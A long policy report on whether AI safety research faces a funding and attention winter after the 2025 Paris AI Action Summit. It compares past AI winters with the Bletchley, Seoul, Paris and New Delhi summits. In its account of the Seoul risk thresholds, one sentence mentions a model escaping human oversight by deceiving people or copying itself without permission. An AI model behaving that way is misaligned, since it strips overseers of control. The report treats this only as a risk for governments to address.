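# Is AI safety research at risk of a funding and attention winter after the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit?

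## What is AI safety research, and what would a winter in it look like?

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), evaluation (testing what a model can do and how it behaves), interpretability (working out what goes on inside it), security, and the governance of AI systems. The field was tiny for most of its short history, and worldwide spending in 2017 was probably about $9 million. AI safety became a subject of diplomacy in November 2023, when Britain convened a summit on it at Bletchley Park. A second summit met in Seoul in May 2024. At the third, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the French hosts shifted the focus from safety to innovation and investment, and some observers began to ask whether the field had passed its peak.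 Two of them borrowed the term "winter" from the history of AI, where it means a period when funding and interest decline sharply.

### The work and who pays for it

Much alignment research starts from how training goes wrong. Researchers at Google DeepMind, among others, have studied goal misgeneralisation, where a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a game-playing agent that always found a coin at the far end of the level during training may still run there after the coin is moved, because running there is what it learned. Interpretability researchers, at Anthropic and elsewhere, examine a trained model's internals to see which features produce an answer, hoping to catch faults that no outside test would reveal. Evaluators test models from the outside. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, tests frontier AI, meaning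 the most capable general-purpose models of the day, for abilities such as breaking into computer networks.

AI safety research has no clear boundary, which makes its size hard to measure. For example, a university project on making image recognition robust to unusual inputs may or may not count. Estimates of academics' contribution in 2023 range from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on whether they include only a small group of specialists or related work as well. Comparisons over time mean little unless they use the same definition throughout.

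Philanthropists, governments, AI companies and universities support AI safety research. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and draws mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Governments pay for research grants and for testing bodies such as UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AI companies employ safety teams, whose cost outsiders can only estimate from headcounts and salaries. Universities contribute professors' time, students and computers, though much of their research money comes from philanthropists or governments.

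These sources overlap, so adding them together can count the same money twice. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $20 million over two years for research on safe learning systems, and $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. Yearly totals also depend on whether they count commitments (money promised in a grant decision) or disbursements (money paid out). In 2021 Open Philanthropy promised $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, for use over five years. Counting commitments puts the whole sum in 2021 and makes funding in the following years look low, while counting disbursements spreads it over the life of the grant.

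### The earlier winters

Popular histories list two AI winters. The first, which historians dispute, lasted from about 1974 to 1980, and the second from 1987 to 1993 or 2000, depending on the account.

In Britain, the winter began with the Science Research Council, which had helped set up a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh in the 1960s with a sizable grant. By the early 1970s, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council doubted that British AI was delivering what its champions had promised, and it asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician from outside the field, for an opinion. In a review that took him thirty-nine working days, Lighthill approved of research on industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but he opposed the ambition to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence, which was the Edinburgh laboratory's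 whole purpose. Agar (2020), in *What is science for*, traced this verdict to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar also showed from the archives that the council had steered its apparently independent reviewer beforehand.

After the report appeared in 1973, most British universities lost state support for AI, and work continued mainly at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. This British winter lasted about ten years, though its size in pounds is harder to establish. In October 1982 a new review recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, and in 1983 the government began funding AI again through its £350 million Alvey programme for advanced computing.

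The American case is less clear. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, had funded most of the country's AI research with few conditions. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted military funding of basic research to work of direct use to the armed forces. The amendment was a reaction to the Vietnam War and to the military's influence over university science, and had little to do with AI. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme on speech understanding at $3 million a year. One of the resulting systems, from Carnegie Mellon University, came close to the targets and may have beaten them, but the parties had never agreed on how to run the tests. Some of DARPA's managers judged the programme a failure, and the agency dropped the planned follow-on.

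People who describe a first winter usually have such cuts in mind. But *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, reports that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much". The agency asked for more interim reports and more tangible results, and researchers felt constrained.

The historian Thomas Haigh went further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a December 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists. The ACM's special interest group on AI had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out, roughly twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, after the supposed worst years of the winter, it had 3,500, or one in every eleven ACM members. Membership is a weak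 measure of funding, since it costs far less than a salary and people can keep it up without a grant. Still, the fact that it nearly tripled suggests that people were not leaving the field. Haigh thinks the story of a first winter took hold because any funding squeeze fell on a few famous laboratories, whose researchers give the keynotes and write the memoirs.

Nobody disputes the second winter. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that reproduced a specialist's judgement from hand-written rules. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation boasted that its program for configuring orders, together with a related one, saved more than $40 million a year. By 1985 companies around the world were spending over $1 billion on AI, some of it on Lisp machines, expensive workstations built for the programming language that American AI researchers favoured. DARPA returned too, launching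 the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, a ten-year, $1 billion programme justified partly by fear of Japan.

At a conference in 1984, during the AI boom, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case that he thought unlikely. In it, the military programme collapses, the start-ups fail, funding disappears, and "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." He said some colleagues called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating.

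It took about three years. In 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp well enough, and a hardware market worth half a billion dollars disappeared within about a year. Expert-system software declined more slowly, and the cause was its need for constant upkeep. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a later column by Haigh in Communications of the ACM, reports that by 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its own systems. Few other companies could afford that. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its self-driving military vehicle, then shifted its computing money towards high-performance machines.

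A two-decade slump followed, according to Haigh. By 2010 English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and between 1995 and 2010 no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. But the decline was uneven. DARPA funded speech recognition on a large scale from 1984 until well into the late 1990s, and the National Research Council cites an estimate of about $250 million for the North American expert-systems market late in that decade. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Part of the field also survived under changed names, as in McDermott's line. Researchers kept working on neural networks, the ancestors of today's models, under the names "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", so a count of the words "artificial intelligence" misses them.

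### Where the comparison breaks down

In both cases, doubts began when AI failed to do what its promoters had promised. Customers buy expert systems because they hope the systems will work, but funders pay for safety research because they worry that an AI system will work very well and do something its makers never intended. Every advance in AI therefore strengthens the case for funding safety research. By this reasoning, the field should attract more money and attention during AI booms, and it would lose support the way AI did in 1987 only if AI itself slumped.

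In the 1960s, worry about AI faded along with belief in AI. A group of American activists and academics petitioned President Johnson in 1964 about the risks of "cybernation", the takeover of work by automatic machines. According to *AI evolution* in Technology's Stories, such fears were fading by the late 1960s, as it became clear that the AI pioneers could not keep their promises, and cuts to military AI funding came later. This is weak evidence because it is a single case and the fears concerned jobs more than catastrophe.

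Safety research outside the AI companies is in much the same vulnerable position as early AI, with few large donors and no product. Haigh attributes early AI's vulnerability to its concentration in a few well-connected laboratories, its need for large and expensive computers, and its lack of anything to sell that might attract other sponsors. In 1966, one damning report from a scientific panel was enough to cut off American funding for machine translation. Progress in AI doesn't protect safety research from a review as damaging as Lighthill's, because a funder could remain alarmed about AI and still conclude that ten years of alignment grants had produced nothing usable.

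The effect of rivalry is harder to classify. In the 1980s, fear of Japan led governments to spend more on AI. A race between states or companies in the 2020s could also increase funding for AI while leaving safety research short of money, if leaders come to see caution as a way of losing. Critics of the Paris summit worried most about this route to a winter.

### The warning after Paris

The phrase "AI safety winter" comes mainly from *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a 2025 commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They called the Paris summit "a setback for global AI risk management". They wrote that the hosts had sidelined the scientists behind an international report on AI risks and had left out any follow-up to the safety promises that companies made in Seoul. At the same time, they expected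 an investment race to heighten the risks, citing $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate project, $112 billion that France committed at the summit, and further large sums from China and the European Union.

Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. They wrote that a winter "must be avoided", which implies it had not yet begun. They gave no figures for safety budgets, the number of safety researchers or public opinion. Their evidence concerns diplomacy and funding for AI as a whole.

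They also gave three reasons for hope. The first was that the summit's side events had shown real progress over the past year in technical and governance research on AI risk. This is good evidence that the field is active, although the work presented in February 2025 came from grants and hiring decisions made well before the summit. Their second reason was the European Union, where a code of practice for general-purpose AI, still in early drafts at the time, contained promising rules on risk management. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had also proposed a European AI research council modeled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory.

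The third came from Britain, which refused to sign the summit declaration, citing a lack of practical clarity on global governance and concerns about national security, but kept funding UK AISI and a research programme at ARIA, its agency for high-risk science. Campos and Touzet took this as a sign that Britain might defend the Bletchley legacy, perhaps in a joint "AI risk management bloc" with the EU. But in the week of the summit, Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) treated the change as a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus.

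For the longer term, Campos and Touzet suggested splitting future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for its public benefits, or, failing that, founding a new forum. Their precedent was the 1955 Geneva conference on the civilian uses of nuclear technology, where talk of benefits helped draw attention to nuclear safety. This example slightly weakens the case for their own alarm, because if a conference about benefits could draw attention to safety, a summit about innovation is weak evidence that concern for safety is dying.

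Others described the same turn differently. *The Paris Summit*, from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, was subtitled "Au Revoir, global AI Safety?". MacCarthy (2025) welcomed the loss of the safety focus in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. Wildeford's main point in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, written that same week, was that the vibes had shifted "and will shift again". It was unclear whether the mood would swing back, but political scientists had a half-century-old model of such swings.

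### How attention fades

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that the American public rarely stays focused on a domestic problem for long, even a serious and continuing one. The problem suddenly becomes prominent, then fades from attention while still largely unresolved. Downs called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. In the first, only experts and campaigners know of the problem. In the second, a crisis alerts the public, who are alarmed but optimistic about a quick fix. In the third, people realize what they would have to give up to solve it. Interest gradually declines in the fourth, and in the fifth the issue enters what Downs, as quoted by the policy scholar Matthew Cahn, called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

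The five stages of this curve are dated so loosely that they can fit most things that rise and then fall. AI safety fits them almost too easily, with Bletchley as the alarmed discovery and Paris as the moment when governments realized what addressing the problem would require. The problem also differs from those Downs had in mind, which were continuing troubles such as pollution that people can get used to. AI changes within months, and each new capability or accident can renew the alarm.

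Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) reviewed later tests of the model. A common criticism is that Downs neglected how new institutions can sustain attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that organisations are busiest during or just after the peak of public concern. An institute that a government founds at that peak may still be hiring after the public has lost interest. A safety budget could therefore grow in the year after Paris even as attention fades, then shrink later.

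Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*, which drew on a review of a decade of opinion polls, found that pollution had largely vanished from people's answers when pollsters asked them to name the country's biggest problems. That decline seems to fit the cycle, but support for environmental protection had held up. Any reading of public attention to AI safety likewise has to distinguish whether people name it as a top problem from whether they support work on it.

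### A test for a winter

In this report, an AI safety winter means a sustained fall in the money, people or attention that AI safety research receives. A funding winter means that total funding is lower across most funders for more than a year and projects close for lack of money. An attention winter is a sustained fall in attention to AI safety among the public, in the news, on political agendas and in diplomacy.

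Only an absolute fall meets this definition, and commentators easily confuse it with other changes. One is a fall relative to spending on AI capabilities. If money for safety doubles while money for building more powerful systems triples, the ratio of safety to capabilities money drops by a third, even though safety research has more money and more jobs than before. The ratio matters to anyone who thinks safety has to keep pace with AI, and it may well be the more important number for the world. But it isn't a useful sign of winter, because in a strong enough AI boom it would fall every year even if safety funding kept growing.

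Labels can also mislead. The Center for AI Policy explains that in English "safety" covers harm in general and "security" suggests an adversary; Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both. If an institute swaps one English word for the other but the same people still study the same dangers on the same budget, a search for "safety" will suggest a collapse that never happened, much as counts of "artificial intelligence" missed neural networks in the 1990s. An institute can also keep its full budget but quietly stop studying systems that escape their developers' control, which is a real loss to safety research that won't appear in its accounts.

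Funders can also replace one another. During the 1970s, the National Science Foundation increasingly took over responsibility for basic computing research in the United States from DARPA, and after DARPA gave up on speech understanding, IBM and other companies carried on. Someone who looked only at DARPA's spending would have concluded that research funding had collapsed. In safety research, a donor's exit counts towards a winter to the extent that nobody replaces the money. When an AI company replaces an independent funder, the company chooses which faults in its products to look for, but that is a loss of independence and should be considered separately from a loss of funding.

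| | What to measure | Counts as a winter | Does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Payments from all four sources, after inflation, within one fixed boundary | Total below the 2024 level for more than a year, most large funders down, projects closing for want of funds | Slower growth; one lean year between large grants; an exit that other funders make good |
| People | Researchers working mainly on safety, wherever they work, and new entrants | Fewer researchers at two yearly counts in a row, with fewer newcomers | Resignations from one company by people who take safety jobs elsewhere |
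| Attention | Repeated poll questions, news coverage, political agendas, summit agendas | Most of these lower than in 2024 for more than a year | One summit; a lower rank among public worries while support for action holds |

The baseline is 2024 because it was the last full year before the Paris summit. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a stricter definition might also set a minimum size for the fall. But counts for AI safety are so rough that a drop of a few per cent would prove nothing, so the definition also requires projects to close, to distinguish a real shortage from an accounting quirk. Where payments are not public, commitments have to be used instead, preferably averaged over two or three years.

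This report assesses money, people and attention separately, because in the 1970s a few celebrated laboratories came under financial pressure while the number of people in the field tripled. It also separates attention by audience, since diplomats may lose interest in a subject just as voters take it up. The summit took place in February 2025, so a winter that began there could not have been confirmed before the spring of 2026.

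## How did the Paris summit differ from Bletchley Park and Seoul?

Governments and companies left the first two summits with unfinished work, much of it due at the Paris summit. Comparing what happened in Paris with what they had said would happen is easier than measuring the summit's mood, which critics complained about.

### What was due in Paris

Britain limited the Bletchley Park summit to 100 people from 30 countries, mostly countries with more advanced AI, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in agreeing to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the British government published.

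The Bletchley Declaration began with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and then warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. This harm could come from deliberate misuse, such as a cyberattack, or from developers failing to keep a model's behaviour in line with human intent. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national policies to address them, including tools for safety testing. They also expected further meetings under the name "AI Safety Summits".

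When leaders met again in Seoul in May 2024, the organisers planned to ask some participants how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments, according to the programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement. China signed neither. The Australian government republished the texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

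In their statement, the ministers set themselves the more demanding task of identifying thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without precautions. One of their examples was a model that could meaningfully help a terrorist group make a chemical or biological weapon. Another was a model that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted proposals ready before the French summit, though they called this only an "ambition".

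Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, accepted a firmer deadline. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy database AGORA reproduces, each voluntarily promised to publish a safety framework by the time of the French summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which the company would consider a model's risks intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or release the model.

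Suppose tests showed that a new model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Under the commitments, its developer should already have decided whether that was intolerable and which safeguards would be enough. But each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". A session where companies had to explain their choices to governments would therefore have been useful.

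### The declarations side by side

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
| Dates | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| Agenda | Risks from frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Investment, public-interest AI, jobs, culture, energy, governance |
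| Company commitments | Access for testing before release | Safety frameworks from 16 companies | No new safety commitments |
| Money | No sum in the declaration | Grants for research | €109 billion for France, €200 billion for the EU, $400 million for Current AI |

Paris was far larger than Bletchley, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. CSIS notes that the summit's size made agreement much harder but helped France attract investors. The list of signatories above follows the copy of the Paris Statement on the site of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), though other counts are slightly higher. The list includes 22 of the 28 countries at Bletchley. The missing six are the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the Philippines.

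Word counts are a crude way to compare the declarations, but they apply the same standard to each. The next table shows counts for the body of each text, excluding titles and lists of signatories. It counts "safe" with "safety", "innovative" with "innovation", "inclusivity" with "inclusive", and all forms of "risk", including "risk-based". It excludes "safeguards" and "including".

| | Approximate length in words | Safety | Risk | Innovation | Inclusion |
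|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1,100 | 15 | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 650 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Paris Statement | 800 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The Seoul leaders used the word "innovation" more often than the Paris signatories did, in a shorter document, and relative to length they also mentioned safety more than twice as often. Use of "risk" fell most steeply, and most of that fall seems to come between Bletchley and Seoul. This timing is partly an artefact of comparing only leaders' texts, because the ministers in Seoul used the word more than twenty times in a separate statement, and Paris produced no such second text.

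The only risk named in the Paris Statement is to "information integrity", roughly the danger of AI-made falsehoods. The signatories wrote nothing about misuse of frontier models, loss of control or thresholds. Three of the six mentions of safety are in a single paragraph, where the signatories commend Bletchley and Seoul and note the voluntary commitments "launched there". They still praised safety, but mainly as the achievement of earlier meetings, so CSIS slightly overstated the change when it wrote that the concept seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

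The signatories' practical promises in Paris concerned access to AI, jobs and energy. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI to narrow the gap between countries with and without access to the technology. The signatories also backed a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs and welcomed another on its energy use. They described their discussion of AI and energy as the first at a summit, although ministers in Seoul had already encouraged developers to consider how much energy their systems consume.

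### The safety report and the missing session

The first International AI Safety Report gave governments the scientific understanding they had asked for at Bletchley. It came out about a week before the Paris summit and ran to 298 pages. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the most cited computer scientist in the world, chaired the work of about 100 experts, with support from more than 30 countries, including France.

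The experts disagreed about how fast AI would improve, and their report allowed for anything from slow to extremely rapid progress. According to Wildeford's summary, they found evidence of emerging risks to national security. More capable AI could help people break into computers or carry out biological attacks, and might permanently evade human control. They judged the techniques for managing these risks immature, but thought progress was possible.

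In Seoul, ministers welcomed an interim version of the International AI Safety Report and looked forward to the final one "ahead of the AI Action Summit". The organisers in Paris gave the report a side event, and the Paris Statement does not mention the report. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, said the report had been "quite literally pushed into a back room" while company executives took centre stage.

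The report still found an audience. CSIS counted around 100 side events over ten days, some of them about loss of human control, and described Bengio as omnipresent at them. Researchers and civil society groups seemed to be attending "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". This is mildly encouraging for the field, but the heads of government were elsewhere, which matters more for diplomacy. The Paris signatories did reaffirm plans for an independent international panel on AI at the United Nations, so the French hosts might answer that scientific advice was moving there. But that panel did not yet exist, while the report was already available.

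The company frameworks also got little attention in Paris. Many of the companies that had signed in Seoul had published one by the deadline, and Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI did so shortly before the summit. But according to CSIS, none of them presented its framework at the event, and they used the stage to show new products instead. Wildeford also noted that Mistral, the French company that President Emmanuel Macron was promoting as a national champion, had signed in Seoul but had not published a framework. He was more worried that no one seemed to care, because voluntary promises work only if somebody shames the companies that break them.

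A session could have covered questions that the new frameworks left open. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the frameworks one by one in his blog post *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. He credited xAI with naming the exact tests it would run for dangerous capabilities, but its draft did not yet give the scores that would trigger precautions. A government official could have asked xAI for those scores in Paris, or asked any of the other companies why their thresholds differed.

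### Vance's speech and the two refusals

US Vice President JD Vance gave his first address abroad on 11 February, three weeks after taking office. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, and that safety had been the title of the conference "a couple of years ago". He said the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" and would depend on building power plants and chip factories (Vance, 2025, *Remarks*). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he attacked the EU's rules on online content and data protection.

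His most substantial argument against safety rules was that the requests for them very often come from companies that already dominate the market. When such a company requests safety regulation, he said, officials should consider whether it would protect the public or the company. His example of small firms struggling with the cost of EU data protection law shows how regulation could favor large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors, while a start-up may have to leave the market.

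Wildeford and Mowshowitz both replied that the large technology companies mostly lobby against AI regulation. Mowshowitz added that they oppose it even more in private, which outsiders cannot check. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who was in Paris for a side event, gave a better answer in *Emergency blog post*. He agreed that regulators should be wary of capture by industry, but argued that the warnings also came from the international report, which seemed well protected from capture, and that company leaders kept raising the alarm even though they had little incentive to do so under the new administration. Vance's point is relevant to how rules should be written, but it does not settle whether the risks are real.

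Near the end of his speech, Vance said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window" (quoted in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle*, 2025). He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. This encouraged Brundage, who called security "the new safety", a neglected problem that needs early investment and could attract support from both parties. Vance proposed no rules for the most extreme risks, but Brundage suggested he might accept light ones, while admitting that this required some reading between the lines.

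The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the Paris Statement for opposing reasons, though news coverage grouped them together. The British thought the text did too little on global governance and national security. The Americans, CSIS reported, disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A stronger passage on dangerous AI might have persuaded the British to sign, but there is no sign that it would have persuaded the Americans.

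Mowshowitz went further and claimed that the US delegation had demanded a text that left out the serious risks, then refused to sign it because of the language on diversity. He offered no document to support this. If he was right, the French hosts deserve less blame for the final wording than most critics gave them. Of the two leading AI powers, only China signed the Paris statement, whereas both had signed at Bletchley.

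### The money

France's headline investment figure was €109 billion, which Campos and Touzet gave as $112 billion. *Paris AI Summit*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes it as private money from French and foreign companies for data centres, semiconductor manufacturing and partnerships. France had identified 35 sites for data centres. Macron promoted the country's nuclear power to the companies that would run them, telling them they could "plug, baby, plug" instead of "drill, baby, drill".

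Wildeford pointed out that nobody had specified how many years the French sum covered or whether it would recur, while the big American cloud companies were already spending around $100 billion a year. He still thought the sum put France much more on track to compete than he had expected.

The European Union announced an even larger total of €200 billion for AI. Over 60 European companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen added €50 billion through a programme called InvestAI. She also promoted supercomputers and AI "gigafactories". Vance left before her speech. CSIS thought it odd that the speech should symbolise Europe's distance from Washington, since she too had emphasised action and optimism.

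Current AI was a foundation that started with $400 million, with hopes of reaching $2 billion or more. Its starting sum was well under one per cent of the investment France announced, but it was the closest the summit came to new funding for the public interest. Wildeford described it as a way to help lower-income countries use AI and called it "clearly a good thing".

None of these headline sums was for safety research. In contrast, *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024), written for the technology site TechRepublic, listed research grants among the main results in Seoul. Around the time of the Paris summit, France and India created national institutes for AI safety or evaluation, and China set up an association with a similar purpose. But Wildeford found that the French and Indian bodies were mainly joint programmes of existing organisations, without new resources. So safety research gained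 little money in Paris, but no funder announced a withdrawal there. The investment made safety a smaller share of AI spending, but that is not the same as a funding winter.

### Failure or overdue correction?

The critics mainly argued that time was short. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and said that the pace of progress called for more focus and urgency. He expected human-level AI by 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". If he was right, governments meeting about once a year had only a handful of summits left before then, and had just devoted one to other topics. One missed summit would matter much less to someone who expects human-level AI in 2050.

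Others objected to the text. Transformer had published a leaked draft before the summit, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group led by the physicist Max Tegmark, urged countries not to sign. The researcher Stephen Casper, quoted by Mowshowitz, compared the summit to an imaginary climate summit that ignored the scientists' reports, raised millions for fossil fuels and ended in an agreement that didn't mention climate change. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the normal use of fossil fuels causes climate change, while much AI investment goes into uses that nobody considers dangerous.

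Transformer blamed national self-interest. It argued that Macron had turned the event into a showcase for French start-ups, and noted that Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral, was a former French digital minister. Mowshowitz gave the harshest verdict. He thought governments in Paris had coordinated against AI safety and that hope for international cooperation on it seemed dead.

These critics remembered the earlier summits rather too favorably. At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. But *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (Computer Weekly, 2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given UK AISI that access by late April 2024. Good wording at Bletchley had not guaranteed that companies would act on it, so the poor wording in Paris may have done less harm than the critics feared. Transformer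 partly conceded this when it called for an end to "polite summit declarations and non-binding commitments".

Some people who welcomed the change simply preferred optimism. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called past summits "pessimistic and foreboding" (Nextgov, *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit*, 2025). For the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) praised "a much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. But the Bletchley signatories had not treated AI only as a safety issue. Their declaration started with AI's benefits for health, education and science, and recommended a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

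The French organisers' better argument was that most of the world had been missing from the conversation. They consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. According to their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, respondents around the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a part in its design and governance. Most of the countries invited to Bletchley had advanced AI. A government with no frontier developer can do little about how OpenAI trains its models, but it has an immediate interest in how AI will affect jobs and whether its citizens can use it. To such a government, a summit devoted to frontier risk could look like rich countries discussing their own companies.

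This explains why the hosts added subjects, but not why they dropped one. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Abhishek Singh of India and Henri Verdier of France, who led the summit's working group on governance, described taking a "broad lens" that explicitly included safety frameworks. The hosts could have added energy and employment to the agenda and still spent an hour on the Seoul commitments.

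Part of the explanation may be that the summit's leaders did not believe in the most serious risks. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, had dismissed existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity) as "science fiction". It was reasonable to doubt the more extreme scenarios, and the experts who contributed to the international report disagreed about the future. But the report also covered hacking and biological attacks, for which there was more concrete evidence, and the leaders in Paris passed over those too.

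### Cause or symptom?

In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute credited Vance's speech with having "reset the global dialogue on international AI policy". Several critics agreed that it had this effect, but deplored it. The speech probably changed little in Paris itself, because the EU's member states had all endorsed the Paris Statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), five days before Vance spoke. Transformer found the final text identical to the draft it had leaked the week before.

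The change of direction began even earlier, and the French plan to broaden the summit was well under way by the time Americans voted in November 2024. The leaders in Seoul already referred to the "upcoming AI Action Summit" in their declaration that May, when Joe Biden was president. In its announcement at the end of the Seoul summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British government reported that countries stressed innovation and inclusivity "ahead of next Summit in France". Singh and Verdier's working group met for seven months, so it must have started by about July 2024.

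The United States changed its policy later and separately. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI policies by executive order and told agencies to remove barriers to innovation, as CIO Dive reported. Vance then presented this existing policy in Paris. The Trump administration may still have influenced the summit's statement during its first weeks in office, as Mowshowitz claimed, but it could not have chosen the summit's name or most of its agenda.

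DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong model in the same month, at a seemingly much lower cost than its American rivals. Mowshowitz thought this had ruined the mood for everyone, because governments saw DeepSeek apparently racing ahead and concluded that restraint was pointless. In his view, though, DeepSeek had not fully caught up and would struggle without enough advanced chips. His account plausibly explains the atmosphere in February, but not the decisions the French had made the previous summer. The investment race had also begun before the delegates arrived. Stargate was announced in January, and pledges on the scale of €109 billion probably took months to arrange.

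The Paris summit mostly reflected at least two separate political agendas. France had wanted a broader and more commercial summit since 2024, while the new American administration wanted less regulation at home and abroad. The two governments disagreed about inclusion, energy and multilateral cooperation, which is partly why the United States refused to sign France's statement. They agreed only on giving safety a smaller place, and appearing at the same summit made that agreement look more coordinated than it was.

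Paris probably did have one effect of its own, because it left companies without a new deadline. The Seoul commitments had given them a date to meet, and several published frameworks in the weeks before it. The British government's official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that further organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Some of these companies might have acted anyway, but the timing suggests that the approaching summit encouraged them. Governments in Paris set no new date for companies to improve their frameworks or for the risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to have ready.

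It was unclear whether many more summits would be held. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no further summits and moving the work to the UN and other existing bodies. India was expected to host the next summit, and Wildeford thought its approach was so similar to France's that it would probably repeat the same mistakes.

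## Did the summits after Paris return to safety?

India, the next host, moved further from safety than France had. Shortly before the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, governments were negotiating a draft declaration that did not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Switzerland, which will host the fifth summit in Geneva in June 2027, started with similar priorities. But in October 2026 members of all six parliamentary groups asked the Swiss government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit, and in November the government said it was ready to accept their motions.

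### The New Delhi Declaration

The Indian hosts built their summit around a principle they translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". They wanted to spread the benefits of AI, especially to countries that cannot yet afford the computers and data it needs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the summit series as starting with the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley, broadening its focus in Seoul and Paris, and turning to AI's real-world impact in New Delhi.

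The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, about a week before the summit. The adopted version, as reproduced in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*, opens in almost the same words, though negotiators may have changed later passages. The draft had seven themes, which the hosts called chakras, each with at least one voluntary product.

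| Theme | Main product |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on wider access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, to help countries copy successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
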